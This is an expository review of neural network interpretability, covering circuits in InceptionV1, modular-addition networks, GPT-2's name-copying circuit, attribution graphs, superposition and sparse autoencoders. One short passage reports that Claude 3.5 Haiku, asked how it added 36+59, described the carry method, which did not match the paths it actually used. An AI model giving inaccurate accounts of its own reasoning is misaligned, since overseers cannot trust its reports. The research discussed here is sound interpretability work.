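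Simon and colleagues admit that theory still plays little part in everyday practice. They have no general, solvable model that captures how nonlinear networks learn, and they don't know why Adam trains language models better than simpler procedures do. Their title is a forecast, and they work on the theory themselves, so the results they list are better evidence for the forecast than their confidence is.

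They would divide the work with mechanistic interpretability researchers as physicists divide it with biologists. Interpretability researchers would find out what the parts of a trained network do. A mathematical theory is poorly suited to that task, since nobody can write an equation that picks out cats. Learning mechanics would explain why such parts form. It would also test assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, for example that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations. A third level, after physics and biology, would be a "psychology" of what a model can do and what goals it has.

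Simon and colleagues say these three levels roughly match Marr's. The match is loose because Marr's questions are all about a system that already works, and don't cover how it came to be that way.

### Which solution a particular network found

The main objection to relying on theories of learning is that knowing the learning rule is not enough to know which solution a particular network has found. Saxe and colleagues show that this is true even of linear networks. They trained pairs of networks on the same data. When the starting weights were small, individual neurons differed between the two networks, but the similarities between items were represented almost identically. This may be why Sejnowski and Rosenberg's versions of NETtalk produced nearly the same tree without any matching neurons, although NETtalk was not linear. When the starting weights were large, the two networks gave the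 same outputs, but even the represented similarities differed.

Nonlinear networks can differ more. Two of them may learn different algorithms for the same task, and they may also behave differently. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of networks that were on the verge of learning a general rule. Because of random variation between training runs, these networks fell into groups that generalised differently and had different internal mechanisms.

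An auditor deciding whether a hospital can rely on a particular network would benefit from knowing that nine in ten networks trained the same way are safe, but would still need to know whether this one is. Someone with the code, the data and the random starting weights could in principle repeat the training and get exactly the same network, but the copy would be as hard to understand as the original.

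Biderman and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to ask why a finished model gave a certain output. They think the question has limited scientific value, because most circuit studies look at one network at one moment, and nobody knows whether the same circuit exists in a network with different starting weights. An explanation of the training process would apply to every network the process produces.

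They also think that explaining how a network learns would lead to better repairs. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the network remained biased. Someone who knew how the bias developed might have prevented it by changing the mix of training data. Biderman and colleagues propose judging theories of training by whether they help people predict, redirect and eventually design what a network learns. They add that success would not prove understanding, since people can also succeed by fitting curves or trying many settings.

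The auditor and the scientist therefore need different things, and a theory of learning mainly serves the scientist.

### What a part's history can show

Naomi Saphra, another of that paper's authors, has argued that training history matters even to someone who only wants to understand the finished network. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) summarises her view that a network may contain vestigial parts, which mattered at some stage of training but may do little afterwards. A researcher who sees only the finished network may invent a purpose for them. The duplicated neurons in Hinton's family-tree network could mislead researchers in a similar way, because they came from how he trained it and not from the task.

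Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues tested the importance of one structure in a language model called BERT. Some of its attention heads, which pass information between words, come to focus on grammatically related words. Chen and colleagues examined copies of the model saved at different points in training and found that this structure appeared abruptly, as the model's error fell steeply, and that its grammatical abilities followed. That sequence could have been a coincidence, so they also trained models while discouraging the structure, and these models failed to acquire the abilities. Craver recommends this kind of intervention, which Chen and colleagues applied to the model's development.

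Researchers can also learn from a network's training history that it has changed its method. In "grokking", a network first seems only to memorise its training examples, then much later begins to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network usually becomes simpler inside as this happens. Copies saved before and after the change could score equally well on the training data but need quite different explanations.

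Barez and colleagues describe how researchers can use copies of a network saved during training to decide between rival explanations. If a circuit is supposed to produce a skill, the network should not have the skill before it has the circuit. This test can rule out an explanation but cannot confirm one, because several circuits may form at about the same time. A part's function may also change during training. Many biologists think that feathers changed function in a similar way, keeping animals warm before any of them flew. Researchers therefore still have to intervene on the finished network to find out what a part does there.

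Researchers need records of a network's training to explain how it learns. Pythia, a family of language models made for research, comes with copies saved throughout training and was trained on a public collection of text. An outside auditor of a commercial model would depend on the company to have kept such copies and to share them.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares most interpretability research to studying the anatomy of an adult organism, and research on training to studying how the organism develops. It argues that watching for early signs of unsafe behaviour during training would be much more powerful than auditing a model afterwards. But researchers would need to know what those signs look like, and they would probably have to explain some finished networks first to find out.

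## 2020 to 2025: tracing circuits inside trained networks

In 2020, Chris Olah's group at OpenAI set out to explain a trained network, using neuroscience and cell biology as guides. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked what people would learn by spending thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and the weights between them. They studied InceptionV1, a network that labels ImageNet photographs.

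Olah and colleagues compared their position with that of the early microscopists. By their account, scientists had made little use of the microscope for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings, which included the first picture of a cell. Hooke's discovery changed biology even though it was qualitative, so Olah's group didn't think it mattered much that their own results were mostly pictures and descriptions.

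Some researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues preferred the natural-science standard that claims about a network should be falsifiable. Someone who understands a small part of a network should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

### Features, circuits and universality

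*Zoom In* made three claims:

- **Features.** The basic units of a network are features, meaning properties of the input that it represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations of a layer, that is, a weighted sum v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … of its neurons. Often a single neuron is enough.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, and people can read algorithms from those weights.
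- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative. They pointed out that one of the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

Universality matters because it determines how much of an explanation of one network applies to others. If every species had cells with completely different parts, biologists would have little reason to study cells in general. Similarly, if every network had its own features, researchers would have to start again with each new one. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four well-known vision networks, but they described this evidence as anecdotal.

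Olah and colleagues also reported that circuits are harder to trace when they contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Some polysemantic neurons seem to arise because the network stores more features than it has neurons, which Olah and colleagues called superposition. For example, a neuron in one layer detects cars by detecting windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

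### Ten neurons that detect curves

Neuroscientists use tuning curves to describe what a cell responds to, but Jonas and Kording's chip study showed how misleading these can be. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) therefore used several independent methods in *Curve Detectors* to test whether ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 detect curves.

They began by using a program to adjust an image's pixels to maximize a neuron's activation. The result was always a curve, even when they set the program to search for varied images. This is causal evidence, because the program added only what raised the activation.

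The results were less clear for ordinary photographs. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. Nearly all the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly contained curves at the right angle, but such strong activations are rare. When the group weighted each photograph by its contribution to the neuron's average activation, clear and imperfect curves made up only 55% of the total. The group thought that much of the rest came from faint curves Cammarata had missed, and supported this with images showing what in each photograph had activated the neuron. This evidence is weaker than the rest because someone still has to judge whether those images show curves.

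Drawings allowed more control. The best ones raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changing the colour or brightness made little difference. As the group rotated a curve, one neuron's response faded and the next neuron's grew, so together the ten neurons covered most orientations. But a barely visible change in angle or curvature could alter a neuron's response dramatically, so these neurons are much less reliable than the word "detector" suggests.

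Unlike a tuning curve, the weights provided evidence of how the curve detectors compute their responses. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, each connected to a later detector by a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one per spatial position. Between detectors of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later detector responds when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. Pieces with the opposite orientation have negative weights and reduce the response. In the layers that follow, neurons for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors, as expected.

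Olah's group also set the weights of a new network by hand, using only what they believed about how the trained network detects curves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-set neurons respond much as the learned ones do to curves across a range of sizes and orientations. This is a demanding test, because a network built on a mistaken account of the algorithm would probably have failed to detect curves.

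At Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels, this is a good explanation of one intermediate step. It covers ten neurons and doesn't show how InceptionV1 classifies a photograph as a cat. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months, although they say the basic function of most groups of neurons is clear at a glance. Polysemantic neurons then delayed the project. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) studied the same layers again using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a larger set of features.

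### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have a better chance of explaining a whole network if it does only one simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Transformers, the design behind most language models, combine attention heads with ordinary neurons.

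Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. The network soon got all the training sums right, but it began to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. In a simpler example with 7 in place of 113, the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced around a circle, a seventh of a turn apart. Adding 5 and 4 then means adding five sevenths of a turn to four sevenths. The total is nine sevenths, or one full turn and two sevenths more. Full turns don't change a position, so the sum lands on 2, which is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

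The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which give the position of a point on the circle. It combines the angles x and y of the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(5 + 4 − c)/7)

A cosine is at its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only if c is 2. The network can compute this score as a weighted sum of the cosine and sine it already has, because each candidate's angle is fixed and can be built into the output weights.

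The frequency k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. With k = 1 they are one seventh of a turn apart, and with k = 2 they are two sevenths apart. Adding the scores for both circles separates the right answer from the wrong ones more clearly.

| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
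| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one circle, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, while adding a second circle raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers its neighbours' to about 0.40. The real network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The first evidence for this account comes from the input weights, which Nanda and colleagues broke down into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five, reproduced the weights from the neurons to the output almost exactly.

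In each of the ten directions given by the output weights, the cosine or sine of the summed angle explained more than 90% of the variance in the activations. A formula with five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the scores for all 113 possible answers to every sum.

These figures show only that the formulas fit, but ablations showed that the network depends on what the formulas describe. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the error much larger, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues erased the ten directions from the activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

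Explaining the finished network also made it possible to measure how its circuit had formed during training. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output at different stages of training and measured the error on the training examples. Early on, this had little effect. After about 1,400 passes, it increased the error more and more, although the network still failed on new sums. The circuit was therefore forming thousands of passes before the test results improved. Performance on new sums jumped only when weight decay, which shrinks the weights much as Hinton did in his family-tree network, removed what the network had memorised.

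This work explains nearly everything a network does at all three of Marr's levels. It states the sum the network computes, gives an algorithm that a person can carry out on paper, and identifies the weights and neurons involved. The explanation is not complete, since 79 of the 512 neurons did not closely fit a formula with a single frequency. The larger limitation is that the network does only one thing, which mathematicians already understood. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that larger models would probably require automated methods.

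### Do all networks find the same algorithm?

Networks trained on the same sums may compute them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They used the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had described. A network whose attention heads gave every position the same fixed weight was just as accurate, but seemed to use another method, which they called the "Pizza".

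A Pizza network also starts with points on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. The direction of this midpoint reveals the sum, while its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are. In the example with 7, the score becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/7)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first makes the right answer score lower for some sums than for others. With k = 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90, but the right answer to 6 + 3, which is also 2, scores only 0.22. A second circle with k = 2 helps, because there the right answer scores 0.62 for 5 + 4 and 0.90 for 6 + 3.

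Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they kept only one of the network's circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the network's output and the Clock formula for 75%. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have been satisfied with 75%.

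They then varied the strength of attention. Networks with strong attention mostly fitted the Clock and those with weak attention mostly fitted the Pizza, with a fairly sharp change between them. Even on this simple task, many networks fitted neither. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on circles at all. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

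This appears to be evidence against universality, but the result is disputed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm in different ways. On this account, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. In the table above, for example, candidates 1, 2 and 3 have positive scores when k = 1, candidates 2, 5 and 6 have positive scores when k = 2, and only 2 is in both groups.

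More abstract descriptions fit more networks, but a description as abstract as "it adds modulo 59" fits all of them and explains nothing. McCracken and colleagues' description is more informative because they derived a prediction from it. Each new frequency rules out many wrong answers, so the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern in networks of several designs.

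Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each kind, and plotted the inputs to the neurons just after the attention heads. If the Clock network had already added the angles, its plotted points would lie on the edge of a circle. Instead, the points filled a disc, as midpoints do, and the two networks looked almost identical.

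If this is right, Nanda and colleagues' account of the middle of their network needs correcting, even though it passed their ablation tests. Most of those tests checked which frequencies matter and how the output weights use them, and the rival accounts agree on both points. The explanation of the best-explained transformer of its time may therefore have been partly wrong, and it took other researchers with rival hypotheses to find the problem.

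The method of analysis can also make similar networks look different. Networks can learn to multiply modulo 113 as well as add, but earlier researchers found many frequencies with no obvious structure in the networks that multiply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the researchers' mathematical tool, which suits addition but not multiplication. Writing numbers as powers turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 3² giving 2 and 3³ giving 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper's analysis labelled numbers by their exponents, it showed that the network uses a few clear frequencies, much as a network that adds does.

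### Choosing between two names

None of this shows that people can explain a language model, which learns from ordinary text and does many things at once. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain one small skill in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The skill was completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" (quoted in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, 2026), where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object.

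Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The main steps are:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. "S-inhibition" heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they make later heads pay less attention to "John".
3. "Name-mover" heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

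Wang and colleagues found these heads by replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences, which removes what the head contributed about this particular sentence, and measuring how much the model still preferred "Mary" to "John". They then tested the whole circuit by ablating every head outside it in the same way, and the preference was still 87% as strong as in the intact model. They also tested whether the circuit left out any important heads and whether each head in it was needed. The first of these tests was only partly successful, because in the hardest cases, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model had quite different effects.

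When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads, GPT-2's preference for "Mary" fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had done little before now copied the name. A damaged brain may compensate by changing its connections, but GPT-2's weights were fixed, so these backup heads responded differently only because their inputs had changed. A lesion experiment can therefore miss an important part of a network even when the network cannot learn.

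The result is an algorithm in Marr's sense, described in terms of attention heads. It is incomplete at the implementation level, because Wang and colleagues left the model's ordinary neurons in place and did not explain them. It also covers very little of what GPT-2 does. The measurements compare two names, so they don't show why the model predicts a name at all. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, the model's top prediction is the right name in about 80% of such sentences.

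### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues needed a long investigation to explain how a model handled one type of sentence. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for diagramming the steps a model takes from any prompt to the next word. They called the diagram an attribution graph and applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

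They first trained 30 million features to replace the model's ordinary neurons, which are often polysemantic. Only a few features are active at a time. Each one takes the activations at one layer as input and adds to the output of that layer and the later ones. Training adjusted the features until their combined output was close to that of the original neurons, but the imitation was far from perfect. In a smaller research model, replacing the neurons with features left the most likely next word unchanged only about half the time.

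To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore corrected the replacement. They measured its error at each point and added the difference back in, so that its output on that prompt was exactly the same as the original's. They also fixed the attention heads to look wherever they had looked in the original model. Once these are fixed, one feature affects another in a simple way:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × fixed weight from s to t

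A program can calculate every such contribution and discard the small ones. People then work out what the remaining features represent by reading texts that activate them, and group similar features together.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first. In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and "capital" activated features that make the names of capitals more likely. Together, these activated features for saying "Austin". The graph also showed a weaker direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both methods.

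The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original. They suppressed the Texas features and replaced them with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the middle step is real, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced California's capital.

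Another graph, for the prompt "36+59=", includes a form of modular addition. One path estimated the total, while another found its last digit, which is addition modulo 10. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1, which did not match the paths in the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples came from that quarter, and they said that even these captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Reading the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. A successful graph describes an algorithm for a single prompt, and further experiments are needed to find out whether the model handles similar prompts in the same way. The graph reveals less about how the model implements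 the algorithm, because the features belong to a trained imitation of the model and the correction terms can hide steps that the features miss.

The method also takes the behaviour of the attention heads as given. For the sentence about John and Mary, a graph of this kind could show that information about "Mary" had reached the output, but not why the heads had attended to "Mary", which was most of what Wang and colleagues had explained.

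## 2022 to 2026: whether to study neurons, populations or learned features

To describe a trained network's mechanisms, researchers have to decide what the parts are, and they disagree about whether these are single neurons, patterns across many neurons, or features that a second network has to extract. Olah's group explained neuron by neuron how InceptionV1 detects curves, while the attribution graphs of 2025 replaced a language model's neurons with learned features. Neuroscientists have argued about much the same question since the 1970s.

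### Single cells and populations in the brain

In 1972 Horace Barlow, who studied vision, proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He suggested that the brain represents a scene with as few active cells as possible, and that each high-level cell stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. If he was right, an experimenter could learn what an animal perceives by recording cells one at a time and finding out what each responds to.

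Cells that respond to faces seemed to fit the doctrine. Charles Gross and others found them in the temporal cortex of monkeys. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described a cell in a human patient that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else they showed. But in a later session the cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared in a television series with Aniston. A patient can look at only a limited number of pictures, so nobody knows what else would have activated the cell.

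In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao described faces by 50 numbers each and found that the firing of a monkey's face cell rose steadily along one direction in this 50-dimensional space. Two faces that looked quite different produced the same response in a cell if they fell at the same point along its direction, so no single cell identified a person. But from about 200 cells together, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at. This is a population code, like the one behind the decoder that adds up arrows to find the direction of an arm movement.

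Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures and then do one of two tasks with them. Many cells had what they called mixed selectivity. A cell might respond to a certain picture, but only in one of the tasks. Such a cell is hard to label, but it helps the cells that receive its output. Suppose a cell should fire when exactly one of two facts, A and B, is true. A weighted sum of a pure A cell and a pure B cell cannot achieve this, because any weights that let each fact alone pass the threshold will also let both together pass it. With a mixed cell M that fires only when both facts are true, the sum

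A + B − 2M

is 1 when exactly one fact is true and 0 otherwise. The mixing was weaker on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that they relied on it. A cell that responds to an odd combination of things may therefore have a definite job.

### Three features in two neurons

Machine learning researchers were having this argument by 2017. Quartz's *MIT researchers can now track AI's decisions back to single neurons* describes two competing theories, one that single neurons detect things like dogs and another that only groups of neurons do. David Bau's team at MIT compared the neurons of image networks with pictures in which people had labelled every pixel, and found many neurons that closely matched a concept. Other researchers had reported in 2013 that random mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons, but Bau's team found that far fewer mixtures than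 single neurons matched a concept.

Individual neurons looked less promising as a unit of study in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation for such polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

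Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and the network has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction in the plane of the two activations, with the directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, the next layer computes a weighted sum of the two activations, which measures how far the activity extends along that feature's direction, and sets negative results to zero.

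| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When two features occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out, so the scheme works only if features rarely coincide. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of cases, compared with half of all cases if each is present half the time. Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so anyone who studied it alone would find it polysemantic.

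Packing more features into the same number of neurons makes the errors worse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of two neurons that represent five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If the five directions are 72 degrees apart and "apple" lies between the other two, the readings are 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart" and 0.62 for "apple", even though "apple" isn't present.

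*Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements when the features are rare enough. In a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, Olah later recalled that he had considered superposition the field's most important open problem.

A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, however, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features occur equally often, never together, and each predicts a different next word. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the network has to guess among three words whenever the neuron is off, and its average error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two features, the network always has to guess between two words,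 but its average error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no superposition is involved. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to train language models in which every neuron has one meaning.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

They tried to extract the features after training instead, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations of the first as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Given a list of activations x, it calculates how active each feature i is:

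fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, cᵢ is a constant, b is a fixed list of constants, and the dot stands for a weighted sum. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions dᵢ of the active features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

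The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on active features. In the example with three features and two neurons, feature B produces the activations −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary containing only the two neurons' axes would need two active features to describe this, with a total activity of 1.37, while one containing B's direction needs only one, with an activity of 1. The penalty therefore pushes the dictionary towards the directions the network uses, as long as the network uses only a few at a time. The researcher has to choose λ. If it is too large, weak features disappear from the description, and if it is too small, too many features are active for anyone to read.

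Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion lists of activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. They had to keep resetting features that had stopped responding to anything. Training doesn't use a feature's effect on the model's output, so researchers can use that effect as an independent check on the feature's label. But Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single measure of whether a dictionary was good and never found a satisfactory one.

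In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude Sonnet, a commercial model. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reports that the researchers found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearby features included those for Alcatraz Island, the 1906 earthquake and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo*. Amplifying or suppressing a feature changed Claude's answers. The researchers had no estimate of how many features they had missed, and thought that finding all of them might take more computing power than training the model had.

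### Why two dictionaries differ

The loss rewards short, accurate descriptions of the activations. It does not measure which features the network uses, and many dictionaries can score almost equally well. One might divide cars into red and blue, and another into parked and moving. The dictionary that training produces depends on its size, λ, and the random starting weights.

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different starting weights. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but different runs shared only about 30% of them. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when several explanations fit the same recordings, but here part of the uncertainty comes from the researchers' own tool.

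Individual features could also be vaguer than their labels. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any text that was vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to that label.

A dictionary of separate directions may also be the wrong kind of description. The network that adds modulo 113 places numbers around a circle. A dictionary could give each number its own feature, but it would not show that 112 is next to 0, which the network's algorithm depends on. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry?* makes this criticism of sparse autoencoders in general. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* describes a model that tracks the position of a car. When researchers moved the model's activations in a straight line from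 one position to another, the output became garbled on the way, and the car sometimes jumped to a different place. Google DeepMind cut back its own work on sparse autoencoders in 2025.

### Splitting neurons by circuit or by vocabulary

Other researchers kept the network's own neurons and tried to separate the meanings within each one. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) did this by looking at the circuits that feed a neuron. They treat a neuron as two "virtual" neurons if one group of earlier neurons activates it for cats and a different group activates it for cars.

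Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) needed only the weights. A neuron's weights imply a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. A neuron with one clear meaning should give a few words extreme scores and the rest scores near zero, a pattern that statisticians detect with a quantity called kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean)/spread)⁴

Avrahamy and colleagues searched each neuron's weights for the directions with the highest kurtosis, and treated these directions as the neuron's separate meanings. Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each score's distance from the mean, so a few extreme scores count for much more than many moderate ones.

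The number of meanings a neuron has depends on how finely the researcher divides them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language models to describe separate conditions under which a neuron responds, then groups similar conditions. One version found about five groups per neuron in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

The best-known polysemantic neuron is still the one in *Zoom In* that responds to both cats and cars. *What are polysemantic neurons?* explains how to test whether such a neuron detects a single property that cats and cars share. If it detected sleekness, for example, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. The article reports that researchers had run such experiments on similar neurons and found that they responded only to cats and cars.

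In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, took this back in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He looked again at the pictures that activate the neuron, asked what they had in common, and saw within seconds that they all contained a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

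Someone who looks for a common shape in a set of pictures will usually find one, so the foxes and pool tables are better evidence than recognizing the shape. The new label is also compatible with part of the old one. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

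Cammarata no longer accepts *Zoom In*'s example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread over dog neurons. He says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from those neurons, and spreading it over them does not help the network if nothing later uses it. He also says he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks stood for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas under superposition one would expect them to combine more unrelated things. This is the best evidence in the essay against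 superposition as a general rule, although it comes from one kind of image network.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining odd combinations by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it first detected as training proceeds. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The Aniston cell that also responded to Kudrow may be a similar case.

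### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

Neurons in recent language models can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. Each calculates two weighted sums, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero:

a = SiLU(g) × u

If g is large and positive, the sign of the activation depends on u. Cammarata therefore treats the positive and negative sides separately and calls them poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

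He examines what activates a neuron, traces how it interacts with the neurons before and after it, and uses AI agents to run experiments that test the explanation. Sometimes a neuron appears to have a separate meaning only because of a fault in the tools. One neuron responded to a seemingly arbitrary mixture of the letters "pr", some Bengali text, and strings of encoded characters. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the strings, he found "pr" words in both.

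Cammarata calls the essay informal and its conclusion a working hypothesis. He says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation the researcher counts. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. He included a rough figure partly because early readers felt lost without one.

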